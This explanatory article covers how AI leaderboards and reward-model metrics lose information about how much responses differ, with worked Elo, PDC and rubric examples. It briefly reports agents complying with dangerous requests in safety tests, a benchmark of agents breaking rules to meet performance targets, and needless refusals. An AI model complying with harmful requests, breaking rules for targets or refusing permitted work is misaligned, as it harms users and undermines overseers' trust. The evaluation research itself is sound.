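Suppose 70% of a leaderboard's votes come from casual chats and 30% from coding. Model P's chat replies give users 0.1 more utility than model Q's, but Q's code works and P's doesn't, a utility difference of 1. With b = 10, P wins 73% of the chat votes and almost none of the coding votes. P therefore gets 51% of all votes and leads by 8 Elo points, although Q gives users 0.23 more utility on average.

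The cause is the Borda rule, which Arena's leaderboard shares with RLHF. Gölz and colleagues therefore say that their bounds for RLHF without a KL limit also apply to the leaderboard. When b is large, the top-ranked model can provide about 1/b as much average utility as another model on the list.

They also warn that the loss could be unlimited if the site pairs models in certain uneven ways, and note that Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that are paired more often. This should bring the data closer to evenly sampled pairs, for which the loss has a limit, but it can't recover the strength of preference, which the votes don't record.

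Separate leaderboards for each type of task help more. In the example, Q would lead a coding leaderboard by a wide margin. Arena has a coding leaderboard, as well as others for fields such as medicine and law. Users within a field can still disagree. Comparing several votes from the same person would help show how they disagree, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that Arena's dataset doesn't identify voters.

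### Failures too rare to move the score

Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of prompts, and each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1. Choosing A then gains 0.2 per prompt on average. Now suppose A also gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and each dangerous answer counts as −500. Choosing A now loses 0.3 per prompt on average, but A's win rate only falls from 60% to 59.94%, and its Elo lead only falls from 70.4 points to 70.0.

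Nobody would notice this drop on a leaderboard. In the *Arena-Rank* example, the top model's score has a margin of error of 6.5 points. Measuring A's win rate precisely enough to detect the drop would take about 2.7 million votes. Even then, a slightly less friendly tone could produce the same drop. Voters would also have to recognise the dangerous answer, which might be the more confident and better written of the two.

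Evaluators have to look for rare failures in order to measure them. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations for its first agent safety leaderboard, published in December 2026. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs, with individual rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

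Repeated runs also show how the failures are distributed. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must be much more likely to comply with some kinds of request than others.

These rates measure how often a model complies, but not how much harm would result. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, grades severity from 0 to 5. It reports both the average severity and the share of scenarios graded 3 or higher. Two agents that each fail in 4 of its 40 scenarios have the same failure rate, but the average can distinguish them if one agent's failures are all graded 3 and the other's are all graded 5. But the average also counts five violations of severity 1 the same as one of severity 5, and the scale alone doesn't establish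 that they are equally bad.

Combining safety and usefulness in one score requires a similar judgement. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Any such score implies how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power assess the frequency and severity of failures separately from average performance, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the reliability of AI agents.

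### Reward models and the sign of a difference

Benchmarks for reward models usually report accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it by giving a reward model 1 for each pair in which it scores the chosen response higher, ½ for a tie, and 0 otherwise. A score of 5.01 for the chosen response and 5 for the other therefore counts the same as 50 and 5.

Ranking accuracy is often a poor guide to how well the trained policy will perform. One reason, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that it counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful, though some do no damage in training or even help. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the policy's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

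Averaging score gaps instead of counting wins doesn't work, because each reward model scores on its own scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured occupational bias as a difference between scores and got 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, but these figures can't be compared.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by comparing gaps within one model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) does this on prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The score for these prompts, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) sets it out, is

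0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin.

The accuracy part requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. The margin part requires the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong answer to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score 5, 4.8 and 4.5 and the best wrong answer scores 3, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both parts. If the first correct answer scores 9 instead of 5, the spread is 4.5, so the model fails the margin part and gets only 0.6. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither result.

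This test uses the size of differences only to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show whether a reward model penalizes a dangerous mistake more than a trivial one.

### The Pearson Distance Correlation

Kaufmann and colleagues designed a measure for this purpose, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Draw two responses y and y′ at random, and record how far apart their true utilities are and how far apart the reward model's scores are, ignoring which response is ahead. The PDC is the ordinary correlation between these distances over many pairs:

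PDC = Corr(|u(y) − u(y′)|, |r(y) − r(y′)|).

It is 1 if the distances are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose responses A, B and C have true utilities of 0, 1 and 10, so the distances are 1 from A to B, 9 from B to C, and 10 from A to C. The table shows four possible reward models, using each pair of different responses once.

| Scores for A, B and C | Distances A–B, B–C, A–C | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
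|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 25 | 2, 18, 20 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5, 5, 10 | 3 of 3 | 0.59 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 9, 1, 10 | 3 of 3 | −0.32 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 1, 9, 10 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

The top three models have perfect accuracy but very different PDCs. The bottom model ranks every pair backwards and still has a PDC of 1.00, because PDC ignores the direction of a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues designed it this way to separate preference strength from order, and they intend it to be used alongside accuracy.

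A PDC well above 0 does not by itself show that a model has learned something about the size of differences. Evenly spaced scores contain only the order of the responses, yet they reach 0.59 here because the two responses at the ends are always the furthest apart. A test of whether strength labels have added anything should therefore include the PDC of evenly spaced scores in the same order for comparison.

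Each distance should be between two responses to the same prompt, because utilities for different prompts have no common zero. But the correlation has to pool the distances from all prompts. Otherwise, a reward model that shrank every difference on medical prompts to a hundredth of its proper size could have a PDC of 1 on each prompt and still make bad trade-offs between medical prompts and others.

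The main limitation is that someone has to know the true utilities. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets generally don't contain them, and suggest an approximation. A developer could substitute stated prices or grades, but a low correlation might then reflect errors in either the reward model or the labels.

### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

An evaluator who wants to know how much better one response is than another could have judges score each response separately (pointwise judging) instead of comparing two (pairwise judging). In the human studies described earlier, comparisons produced more agreement about order than ratings did. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges' comparisons of robot videos also matched human experts better than the judges' scores did. On 20% of the pairs in the training data, the video with the higher score lost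 the direct comparison.

The method resolves conflicts between the comparisons and the scores by changing the scores. For example, if the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method averages the 3 and the 2 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. The scores no longer contradict the order, but the method doesn't check whether the distances between them are right.

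Comparisons and scores can also differ without either being wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases where a judge's verdicts look decisive although its average scores for the two responses barely differ. A judge might prefer one response ten times out of ten but score the two 8.1 and 8.0. If they differ only by a corrected typo, both judgements are reasonable, because the corrected response is better but only slightly.

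Judges often disagree about whether a difference is large enough to count. *MindTailor* (2026) compared three AI judges in pairs. Each pair agreed 66–76% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 82–91% of the time on items that neither judge called a tie. In an earlier study of human judges, which *MindTailor* uses as a reference, the figures were about 63% and 81%.

Raw agreement makes AI judges look better than they are because it includes agreement by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgements. On one benchmark, correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. For example, if two judges agree on 65% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30.

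Two of the judges, both in commercial use, gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but strongly favoured responses in a particular position. A judge that always picked the response on the left would be perfectly consistent but useless. Bias towards longer answers was small for all 21 judges, at least with the one set of instructions the researchers used.

Evaluators can limit position bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same response wins twice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did this when comparing systems that look up documents before answering. Its detailed rankings still depended on the judging procedure, though its broad tiers did not. Small gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard may likewise depend on how the responses were judged.

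Rubrics can include severity explicitly, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* put work in the intended order less reliably with a rubric than by comparing. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that AI judges still show position bias when they use rubrics. Evaluators can sensibly use comparisons to decide which response is better and rubrics or scores to estimate how much the difference matters, after checking that repeated scores agree.

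### When order is enough

| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Which model do users prefer more often? | Order |
| Which of several drafts should a user see? | Order |
| Is a better model worth its higher price? | Size, in a unit comparable with money |
| Does better everyday help justify a rare danger? | Size of both, and how often each occurs |
| Which model gives users the most utility on average? | Size, comparable between people |

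Arena's rankings of agents have moved towards measuring how much models differ. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and measures signals from each session, instead of using pairwise votes. When the agent leaderboard started in June 2026, the signals included whether users marked a task as successful, whether they praised or complained about the work, and whether the agent tried to use tools that don't exist. Arena calculates each model's effect on every signal and averages these effects into a "net improvement".

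A buyer can compare this figure with the price. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and $1.78 per task, and GPT 5.6 Sol at +10.86% and $1.38. If the percentages were rates of successful tasks, the extra 1.33 points would cost 40 cents per task, or about $30 for each additional success. Whether that is expensive would depend on the task, since $30 is little for a legal contract but a lot for a short poem. But the percentages average several signals with equal weight, so a call to a nonexistent tool counts as much as a failure that the user confirmed.

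A composite score can also hide the part a buyer cares about. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points at a median cost of $33.11 per task, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,329 points at $8.38. On task completion alone, Sonnet is slightly ahead, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. A buyer who only needs the code to work might reasonably choose Sonnet, while one who values the other signals would need to decide whether they are worth almost $25 more per task.
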